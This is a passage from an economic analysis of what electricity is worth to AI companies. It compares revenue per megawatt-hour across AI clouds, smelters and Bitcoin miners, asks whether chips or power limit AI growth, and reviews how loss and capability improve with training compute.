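| Anthropic, inference only | Up to $5,700 | August 2026 | Dylan Patel: revenue per MW ÷ 8,760 |
| World economy | About $4,100 | 2025 | GDP ÷ electricity consumption |

The last row shows how odd this measure is. The world economy gets over four times as much per megawatt-hour of electricity as the median AI cloud does, even though GDP, unlike the other rows, leaves out the cost of materials and services that firms buy from one another. As with the hair salon, the higher figure is no reason to send the clouds' power to the average business, which already has all the electricity it wants. Counting fuel as well as electricity cuts the world's figure to a fifth, or around $800.

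### What buyers pay for power

Molly Beerman, the finance chief of the aluminium company Alcoa, told an investor conference in December 2025 that smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour and that data centres are paying more than $100. Alcoa wants cheap power and has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, but the arithmetic of smelting supports her figure for smelters. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes 14 MWh, so the power costs $490 at $35 per MWh and $1,400 at $100. The higher figure is nearly half the world price of the metal, and the smelter still has to buy ore and pay its workers.

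High power prices also affect users other than data centres, including any smelter that buys at wholesale prices. Wholesale power on the grid that PJM operates in much of the eastern United States averaged $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *The AI Energy Premium*, which cites the region's market monitor.

Even $137 is tiny next to Anthropic's revenue per megawatt-hour, but AI companies rarely need to bid as much as $1,000. A smelter drops out of the bidding well below $100, and a supplier who asked for $1,000 would lose the sale to someone willing to build a gas plant. Power is therefore worth at least as much to data centres as they pay for it, but the price gives little indication of how much more they would pay.

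Hans Royal, an energy analyst, has tried to estimate the most that AI companies would pay for electricity. His measure, the Compute Heat Rate, is revenue per megawatt-hour minus a required profit margin and all costs other than electricity. New Project Media's *Hans Royal's Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth* gives his estimates for early 2026 as $53,650 per megawatt-hour for inference on the most advanced models and $6,350 for a blend of all AI work. PJM cited his measure in a paper on reliability, arguing that current price caps may be too low to persuade data centres to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

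Royal subtracts the right things, but his inputs look far too generous. His blended figure after costs is higher than Dylan Patel's peak revenue for Anthropic before costs. An example in Royal's newsletter, Compute Heat Rate, shows where the excess comes from. He assumes that a chip drawing one kilowatt produces 2,500 output tokens per second, all sold at the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $30 per million. That makes $270 an hour, or about $208,000 per megawatt-hour after allowing for cooling and other overheads. If half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW earned money at that rate, its revenue would be $1.7 trillion a year, but its actual annual rate in April 2026 was $24 billion. Real chips must be producing far fewer paid tokens than Royal assumes, at lower prices, or both.

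The premium that AI companies would pay to get power sooner is another measure of what it is worth to them. *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, finds that a large cloud company would pay about $450 per kilowatt to open a data centre one year earlier, almost 25 per cent on top of a generating capacity cost of $2,000 per kilowatt. The Louisiana estimate implies far more. Subtracting the $200 million a month that Anthropic might pay to lease the chips leaves $1.1 billion, or $3,300 per kilowatt for a single month. CRA assumed an ordinary cloud data centre costing about $12 million per megawatt, whereas the Louisiana estimate is based on every chip earning a top lab's inference revenue from the first day, which few sites will match. Still, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that developers are planning their own gas plants because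 connecting quickly pays so well.

### The Hawesville smelter

Century Aluminum's smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, opened in 1969 and closed in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up the price of natural gas. Home writes that the company expected to restart it within a year, but it never did. In early 2026 it sold the site to TeraWulf, a former Bitcoin miner that now develops data centres. The site came with high-voltage lines, a working substation and about 480 MW of available power (Plautz, 2026, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*).

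TeraWulf may well collect less revenue from the site than the smelter could have, although Home sees the sale as a win for AI over aluminium. At its full capacity of 252,000 tonnes a year, the smelter would have sold $1.3 billion of metal at the American price. A landlord charging TheEnergyMag's median rent for the same 480 MW would collect about $740 million a year. TeraWulf's tenants should earn much more than that from the same power, but they will also have to buy the chips.

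Tariffs should have helped the smelter pay more for power. If Hawesville used all 480 MW at full output, it needed 16.7 MWh per tonne, so paying $100 per MWh instead of $35 would have added about $1,100 to the cost of each tonne, half the premium on American metal. But a change of policy can remove a tariff, and a restart is slow and expensive. Alcoa estimates that reactivating one idle line in Indiana, with about a fifth of Hawesville's capacity, would cost around $100 million and take a couple of years. An owner would want cheap power under a long contract before spending that much, and a data-centre developer was offering to buy the site immediately.

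Century is a partner in the planned Oklahoma aluminium plant, where electricity is cheaper than in Kentucky. Emirates Global Aluminium holds 60 per cent of the venture. When Home wrote, the partners had no power contract, and he thought they were unlikely to produce any metal before 2030.

Most of the industry's decline also came before the growth of AI. S&P Global counts 25 active American smelters in 2000 and four in January 2026, and blames decades of expensive power. Beerman doubts that data centres compete "head-to-head" with the smelters Alcoa already runs. Aluminium Today (2025) quotes her as saying that smelters survive where they matter to the local economy. At Massena, New York, Alcoa is the main employer, and the New York Power Authority, a public utility, is its partner. In Iceland, developers built power stations specifically for the aluminium industry. She expects competition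 from data centres to hurt new smelters, which have no such arrangements. Hawesville also lacked this local importance, since it had stood idle for years and had few jobs left to protect.

### Why Bitcoin miners want AI tenants

Bitcoin miners offer a cleaner comparison, because the same company can use the same grid connection for mining or AI, and many are switching to AI. According to TheEnergyMag, listed miners cut their Bitcoin computing by 15 per cent in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline has other causes, since computing across the whole Bitcoin network fell by 10 per cent. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) reports that listed miners had reached that share by November. Basis Desk describes Hut 8, Soluna and MARA rewriting contracts to move hundreds of megawatts to AI.

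A miner who becomes a landlord may not gain any revenue, since the median rent of $175 per megawatt-hour is slightly less than the $179 from the newest mining machine. But if power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner of the newest machine keeps $129 and the owner of an S21 Pro keeps $63, and either amount could shrink next week. A landlord whose tenant pays the power bill keeps the whole $175, perhaps under a contract that lasts a decade or longer. Both still have to recover what they spent on machines or buildings, and converting a mining site for AI is expensive.

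AI tenants want the miners' grid connections. Parekh writes that miners picked up sites the big cloud companies had passed over, including old smelters and failed hydrogen projects. The data-centre company Stream has just bought two sites of failed hydrogen projects, and Anthropic is in talks to lease up to a gigawatt from Stream. This is some evidence that AI can outbid hydrogen producers, as the table implies, although the hydrogen projects had already failed.

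### Revenue is a poor guide to the return

Bitdeer's AI cloud earned $1,213 per megawatt-hour, the most of the four companies in its group, but still lost money. A firm can raise its revenue per megawatt-hour just by packing more expensive chips into the same building. Six landlords that already had AI tenants were spending heavily on new sites. In one quarter, their total capital spending was nearly 15 times their AI revenue. This year's revenue can't show whether that spending will pay off over many years.

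Anthropic's third quarter is a larger example. Its revenue rose by almost half from the previous quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion. The company also attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter.

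The high price of compute is some of the best evidence for AI's advantage, because it shows what a lab will pay for the next unit. Dylan Patel says that compute usually costs $10 to $15 million a year per megawatt, or about $1,100 to $1,700 per megawatt-hour. He says SpaceX has rented some to Anthropic and Google for $25 to $40 million, or about $2,900 to $4,600 per megawatt-hour. The buyers presumably expected to get at least that much value from it. But the price covers chips, building and power together, so they are mostly paying for working chips.

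Other evidence suggests that much of AI's work is worth far less than the average. Royal's generous estimates fall to about $250 per megawatt-hour for commodity inference in Compute Heat Rate's *The Good Citizen Paradox*. In *PUE vs CHR (the "Compute Heat Rate")*, Royal describes a hypothetical data centre whose jobs would stop if power reached $80 per megawatt-hour. A company with spare capacity after serving its best customers would take on this kind of lower-value work.

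Bitcoin miners as a group earn far less from an additional megawatt-hour than from the average one, because the network issues new coins on a fixed schedule, however much electricity they use. A miner who uses one more megawatt-hour earns about the average amount, but nearly all of it is revenue that other miners lose. If the industry doubled its electricity use with equally efficient machines and the price of bitcoin stayed the same, revenue per megawatt-hour would fall by half.

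AI differs in that more compute does produce more answers, but nobody outside the labs can see what the last megawatt of inference earns. The labs' split of compute gives a hint. If 60 per cent goes to research and training while inference earns up to $50 million per megawatt, either the labs expect research to earn more in the long run, or they doubt that another megawatt of inference would earn close to $50 million. Dylan Patel believes they expect research to earn more, and he expects the share for research and training to rise further.

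## How much of AI's revenue is a return to energy?

Anthropic's revenue of $2,100 to $2,500 per megawatt-hour has to pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. There is no natural way to split it among them, because chips and electricity are useless without each other. A server designed to draw 8 kW does nothing without power and works no faster with 16 kW available. Economists say that such inputs work in fixed proportions, meaning that whichever runs short limits output and more of the other adds nothing.

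The power needed for a given amount of computing is less fixed over several years, because owners can replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Dylan Patel says the chips going into data centres in 2026 do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But the owner of a particular set of chips can't do much to reduce the power they need, so the most useful measure is the money left for electricity after the owner has paid for everything else.

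### What one gigawatt costs a year

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of the research group's estimates, puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, as of May 2026. The gigawatt is the rated power of the computing equipment. To add the two costs together, Epoch AI multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to repay it with interest over its life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A split of about $24 billion for the first and $14 billion for the second fits the published total:

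- Servers and networking: $24 billion × 0.24 = $5.8 billion a year
- Buildings, cooling and power equipment: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion a year
- Running costs, including electricity: $0.9 billion a year
- Total: $8.5 billion a year

Servers make up $5.1 billion, or 60 per cent, of the total. A 9 per cent cost of capital yields both factors if the chips last about five and a half years and the buildings about 14, although other combinations also fit.

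Epoch AI assumes that the machines draw 71 per cent of their rated power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent. The site therefore uses about 7.1 TWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $590 million, or 7 per cent of the yearly total. Dylan Patel's figures for a single chip imply the same share. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years and doubling the price of power would add ten cents.

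Other estimates of the total are somewhat higher. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a post on an online forum, gives $9 to $11 billion a year per gigawatt and attributes about a quarter of that to NVIDIA's profit margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the up-front cost of the largest sites at $44 billion per gigawatt, which would be $9.9 billion a year using the same capital recovery factors.

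### The most a site could pay for power

The most that an owner could pay for electricity without losing money is:

**Highest affordable price per MWh = (yearly revenue − yearly cost of everything except electricity) ÷ MWh used in the year**

For Epoch AI's site, everything except electricity costs about $7.9 billion a year. The table applies the formula at three levels of revenue. The lowest, $10 billion, is the bottom of Dylan Patel's range for renting out a gigawatt of compute. The middle, $20 billion, is what his figures imply for Anthropic across all its compute. The highest, $50 billion, is his peak for the part of that compute that serves customers. The first row uses Epoch AI's assumptions, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

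| Assumption | Total yearly cost | Revenue of $10bn | Revenue of $20bn | Revenue of $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | $8.5bn | $300 | $1,700 | $5,900 |
| Chips last 3 years | $13bn | Below zero | $1,100 | $5,300 |
| Chips last 7 years | $7bn | $500 | $1,900 | $6,100 |
| Capital costs 5% a year | $7.4bn | $450 | $1,900 | $6,100 |
| Capital costs 15% a year | $10.1bn | $75 | $1,500 | $5,700 |

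Epoch AI calculated the totals for three-year and seven-year chips. The cost-of-capital rows keep the lives of five and a half and 14 years. The $5,900 in the last column is higher than the $5,700 of revenue per megawatt-hour quoted earlier because this site draws about 810 MW on average, so the same revenue is divided by fewer megawatt-hours.

At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the return to energy depends almost entirely on the chips. If they last only three years, the owner loses money even with free electricity. Small cloud companies are likely to be in the bottom row, because *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) finds that most of their projects earn a return in the mid to high teens of percent. They could pay about $75 per megawatt-hour for power, slightly less than the $83 it costs in Epoch AI's model. For a lab with $50 billion of revenue per gigawatt, none of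 these assumptions matters much.

But the $50 billion column leaves out the compute that labs use for research and training. Including it lowers the ceiling to $1,700, the same as in the middle column, so the middle column is a better guide to what a lab could pay over several years.

The site costs also exclude the lab's staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns roughly $14 million per employee. If each employee costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, staff would cost $1.4 billion of the $20 billion and reduce the ceiling from $1,700 to about $1,500.

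Even then, the ceiling doesn't measure what energy contributed, just as Handmer's ten cents of electricity didn't produce the whole $1,000. At $20 billion of revenue, the owner could pay up to $12.1 billion a year for electricity or up to $16.6 billion for the servers, but not both.

The electricity supplier receives about $0.6 billion, or 3 per cent of the revenue. The $11.5 billion left after costs goes to whoever has the bargaining power, which depends largely on which input is scarce.

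### When the chips are already waiting

If an owner has chips sitting idle in a warehouse and their cost is sunk, a kilowatt-hour is worth to the owner the rent the chips would earn by using it.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes a market rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100 and an average draw of 7.3 kW for an eight-chip server. At that rent, the server would earn $19.20 an hour, or about $2,600 per megawatt-hour it uses. This is roughly 30 times the electricity price in Epoch AI's model.

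For a company that has not yet bought its chips, the figure is less than half as large. Of Dylan Patel's $1.40 an hour, about $1.30 pays for things other than electricity. Subtracting that from the rent leaves $1.10 an hour, or $1.20 per kilowatt-hour. If more companies bought chips and competition pushed the rent down towards $1.40, the remainder would shrink until it barely covered the power bill.

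Newkirk and colleagues use the $2.40 to study how a new data centre in the United States should get its power. They model a site with 100,000 H100s at each of 4,317 locations and compare four power sources: a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of private solar farm with batteries. One solar design converts its output to alternating current, which the grid uses, while the other avoids some equipment and energy losses by keeping it as direct current, which chips use.

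For each option, the model simulates the site's demand hour by hour, including cooling in the local climate, and finds the cheapest design that meets it at least 99 per cent of the time. It then adds the rent that the chips would have earned while the site waited for power. The paper divides this total cost by the energy delivered and calls the result a speed-adjusted cost of energy. The solar farms take two years to build and the gas plants about four, while a grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region.

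The grid is usually cheapest on the price of energy alone. After the adjustment, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15. If gas plants took only three years, solar would still be cheapest in about 55 per cent of locations, gas in 35 and the grid in 9.

A rough calculation shows that expensive power can be worth buying if it is available sooner. The solar farm would supply power in West Texas at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents, so a site with 100,000 chips would pay about $200 million a year more for solar. But the site would lose $2.1 billion in rent for every year it went without power, so starting a year earlier would pay for more than a decade of the extra cost.

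The same logic limits how reliable the supply needs to be. Going from 90 to 99 per cent uptime is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each additional nine is worth roughly a tenth as much as the one before. In the model, the value of compute alone doesn't justify 99.9 per cent uptime at any location, so the 99.99 per cent in Handmer's solar design looks excessive.

The model overstates the cost of waiting because it counts the full rent as lost each year, as if the owner had bought the chips on the first day. A sensible company would order them to arrive when the power did, and would lose only the profit, which is about $1 an hour for an H100 on Dylan Patel's figures. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar and the grid would be equally attractive at a chip value of $1.61 an hour in the median location. At $1, waiting for the grid would therefore be better in more than half of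 the country.

A lab that expects to earn several times the market rent could still justify the rush, and the paper treats $2.40 as a minimum for such a lab. Its estimate of grid costs is also low, because it leaves out the new lines and substations that a large site may need. On the other hand, the paper doesn't account for differences in how long permits take, and some of the equipment for large direct-current sites is not yet on the market. The finding that speed matters more than the price of energy seems sound for firms with chips or very profitable customers. The 85 per cent figure depends too much on the full $2.40 to be a good guide to what everyone should build.

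### Which is scarcer, power or chips?

Musk expects power to be the binding constraint on AI, and Handmer expects chips to be. Dylan Patel agrees with Handmer, partly because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has finished a data centre in as little as eight months. For a while, the industry got around this by moving factory capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips. But NVIDIA is now the largest customer of TSMC, which makes its processors, and of SK Hynix, which makes memory, so there isn't much capacity left to take from other products.

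By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. His calculation goes as follows:

- A gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 of a slightly older type and 170,000 of memory.
- These need around 2 million passes through an EUV machine.
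- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
- ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

That ceiling is nearly seven times the 30 GW he expects the world to add in 2026, so EUV machines can't be the main limit yet. His firm identifies advanced wafers and memory as the current limits. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's most advanced widely used process to exceed its capacity in the second half of 2026, and reported that memory factories were already more than 90 per cent full.

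He thinks power is easier to expand because there are so many ways to generate it. Three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but his firm counts 16 suppliers of gas-fired generating equipment of all kinds, including converted aircraft engines and ship engines. An expensive plant might cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500. He estimates that the difference would add a few cents an hour to the cost of a chip. At 1.3 kW of capacity per chip, a 20-year life and a 9 per cent cost of capital, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt does come to a little over three cents an hour.

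He also argues that batteries and backup plants could cover the few hours a year when demand peaks. The American grid could then use capacity that mostly sits idle to serve perhaps 200 GW of data centres, although he admits that changing the rules to allow this would not be easy.

Many people disagree with him about the present. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) agrees that energy is holding back construction but argues that the country has enough electricity and can't get it to the data centres. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* (May 2026) likewise finds that planned power stations look sufficient on paper and that generating capacity is not the critical bottleneck.

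The delays are long enough to make this plausible. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of more than five years for grid connections in some regions, four to seven years for new gas turbines, and several years for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers. American utilities also saw little growth in demand for about 25 years, and the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that they "got out of practice" at building.

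*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that AI in the United States used about 65 TWh in 2024. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that much energy could produce 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world. Actual use in mid-2024 was about 125 tokens per person per day, so the paper concludes that the shortage was of installed hardware, not energy.

This doesn't follow. AI had already used the 65 TWh of electricity, so it was not available to power more chips. On their figures, all of the world's tokens needed only about 0.2 TWh a year, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the consumption unexplained. Training, which they put at 30 to 40 per cent, accounts for some of it. The remaining gap suggests that they underestimated the energy per token, the number of tokens, or both.

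The count was also out of date by the time they published. They cite 980 trillion tokens a month for Google alone in mid-2025, or about 4,000 a day per person. Their numbers can't show which input was scarce in 2024 and are even less informative about 2026.

Prices are a better guide. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year and that the rent on a one-year H100 contract had risen 40 per cent since October 2025. Wholesale power prices on the PJM grid rose about 75 per cent over a similar period. The rise in memory prices suggests that chips are scarcer than power, but the comparison is imperfect because both industries also ration without raising prices. TSMC allocates wafers among its customers, and grid operators make new customers wait in line.

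Another sign would be which input is sitting idle, and the evidence goes both ways. Dylan Patel said in March that Google was filling its data centres with NVIDIA chips because it couldn't get enough of its own, which suggests a shortage of chips. In the same interview, he said several cloud companies had fallen behind on their promises because their buildings were late.

Power and chips can both be scarce at once because the two shortages apply on different scales. An extra 100 MW would be worth a great deal to a developer in Virginia who has customers and chips on order but no grid connection. But if the world's output of chips is fixed for the year, many of the chips for that site would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The developer's gain is then partly another site's loss, as when Bitcoin miners compete for the same coins.

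Chips seem to limit the total amount of AI compute in 2026 more than power does, while power and grid connections determine where much of it goes and how soon it starts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Who collects the scarcity rent?

Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company needs to charge $4.92 an hour for each NVIDIA Rubin chip to earn its usual return of 15.6 per cent. A customer could pay up to $12.25 an hour before the previous generation of chips became better value. The $7.33 difference is far more than the cost of the chip's electricity, which is about 20 cents an hour at 2.3 kW.

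While chips are scarce, that money could go to any of the companies that help make or own them. Memory makers have taken a large share by raising their prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024. TSMC and NVIDIA have held back on price increases. Nishball and colleagues think NVIDIA wants to avoid attention from competition regulators and TSMC values long relationships over a quick profit.

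Much of what they forgo goes to the labs. Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to the same analysis. Labs that signed long contracts before rents rose do especially well, because they keep paying the old price.

Companies that already own working compute can also earn a lot by renting it out. At the highest price SpaceX has charged, $40 million a year per megawatt, one year's rent on a gigawatt would exceed the $38 billion that Epoch AI's site costs to build. Dylan Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt, because most developers have to agree on a price early. They need a signed customer before they can borrow the money to build, while SpaceX and Meta can afford to build before they have a buyer.

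Litowitz and colleagues doubt that chip designers can keep high margins forever. Chips last for years, so each new generation competes with millions of old ones, and buyers have a reason to wait if they expect a much better chip soon. This is a well-known problem for sellers of durable goods. Litowitz and colleagues concede that it matters little during a shortage, when buyers who wait have to go without chips.

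If power is the scarce input, the gains go first to people who already have a grid connection or a place in the queue for equipment. Former Bitcoin miners became landlords because they already had grid connections. Some buyers of gas turbines have tried to resell them at a profit to data-centre developers, and Dylan Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple. Owners of power stations that sell at market prices also gain.

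Chip designers can profit from a power shortage too. Litowitz and colleagues report that Jensen Huang extends his point about tokens per watt, arguing that a rival's less efficient chips would be a bad deal even if they were free. If there are buyers for the extra tokens, NVIDIA can charge for part of the value of the electricity its chips save.

Regulated utilities collect very little of this. In much of the United States, regulators set their prices to cover costs plus a permitted profit, and CRA puts their typical return on equity at around 10 per cent. A utility that connects a data centre two years early may save the owner billions of dollars but can't charge for connecting it sooner, so it has much less reason to hurry than the companies waiting in its queue.

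## How much better do models get with more training compute?

Labs put about 60 per cent of their compute into research and training, according to Dylan Patel's figures. Whether this is a good use of electricity depends on how much the extra training improves a model and how much more people will pay for the improvement.

### What prediction loss measures

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Prediction loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.3, 50 per cent gives 0.69 and certainty gives zero.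 The model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the start of a sentence doesn't settle how it ends. A sentence that begins "I really like" could end with "trains" or many other words. The loss therefore has a floor, and only the part above it, called the reducible loss, can fall.

### How loss falls with compute

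Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They found that loss falls as a power of compute:

**Loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050**

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and training tokens (0.095), as long as nothing else limits performance. Under the formula, the loss keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before it got there.

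*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised labs to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a lab would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed clearly better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change was worth as much as using 1.75 times the compute for small models and 4 times the compute, and so 4 times the electricity, for the largest.

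Their formula for the loss has three parts:

**Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

The loss is the sum of a floor of 1.69, a term for having only N parameters, and a term for training on only D tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.0835 and the token term is 0.1632, so the reducible loss is 0.247 and the total is 1.937.

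If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, or 3.16. The table repeats this step three times. Its last column assumes a chip that draws one kilowatt and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly like an H100.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
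| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ operations) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | 400 MWh |
| × 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 | 4,000 MWh |
| × 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 40,000 MWh |
| × 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 | 400,000 MWh |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 29 per cent, so halving the loss takes about 100 times the compute. The first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.072 for an extra 3,600 MWh. The third lowers it by half as much for 100 times the extra energy, so each extra megawatt-hour reduces the loss by only a two-hundredth as much. Even so, Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, which draws about 810 MW on average, would use the 400,000 MWh in the last row in about three weeks, at a cost of about $33 million.

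The exact percentage is less certain than the formula suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The program that chose the formula's constants had stopped too early, and rounding had made the result worse. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 per cent. The corrected fit also raises the floor to 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla with a reducible loss of only about 0.16. According to a textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such laws are local descriptions, and the slope can differ between ranges of compute.

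### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

Customers pay for the work a model does rather than for lower loss, and a slight improvement in reliability may greatly increase the amount of work they can hand over to it.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A correct job is worth $50, and a spoiled one costs $100 to fix. A model that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong finishes only 37 per cent of jobs correctly, so using it would lose money. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by 30 per cent, in line with the reducible loss.

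| Tenfold increases | Errors per step | Jobs done correctly | Average gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | −$45 (not worth using) |
| 1 | 0.70% | 50% | −$26 (not worth using) |
| 2 | 0.49% | 61% | −$8 (not worth using) |
| 3 | 0.34% | 71% | $6 |
| 4 | 0.24% | 79% | $18 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 85% | $27 |

The first two increases in training compute earn nothing. The third is worth $6 a job, the fourth another $12 and the fifth another $9, so the financial return rises for a while even though the error rate falls by less each time. One trained model can do any number of jobs, and gaining $12 on each of a hundred million jobs would pay for a very large training run.

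The example is invented, and real error rates may not fall in proportion to loss. Even in the example, a lab that stopped after two tenfold increases would have spent 100 times as much on training without selling anything more. The threshold also depends on the cost of a spoiled job, so an investor can't predict from the loss curve alone what the next tenfold increase will earn.

OpenAI's figures show that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical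 probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token. Better prediction doesn't account for all of the improvement, since OpenAI had also changed how it trained its models after pretraining.

### Pretraining has not levelled off

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

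This is good evidence that pretraining still works, but it doesn't measure the return to compute. Raschka points out that the chart's horizontal axis shows dates and would prefer that it showed training compute. OpenAI may have used much more compute, better methods or a higher share of code in its training text. More code would lower the loss on a code test by more than it improved the model in general.

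Labs could also run short of text. By Hoffmann's formula, even a model of unlimited size, if trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, would have a reducible loss of 0.163, two thirds of Chinchilla's own reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need between 292 trillion and 1,425 trillion tokens, depending on the method. They had already trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia more than three times over. If good text ran short, labs would have to train models on the same material again, and each extra megawatt-hour of pretraining would be worth less. OpenAI's results suggest that this had not stopped progress by late 2026, at least for code.

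### Training by trial and error

After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese news page, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives examples from Kaplan's article, with each model's score on a general index of capability:

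| Model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so part of the gap comes from extra computation at the time of use. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3.

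Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change across the industry. The best score on Epoch's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time that labs adopted reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Returns to reinforcement learning follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures the share of 1,000 unseen problems that a model solves as training goes on, and fits an S-shaped curve to it. The share rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

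**Share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)**

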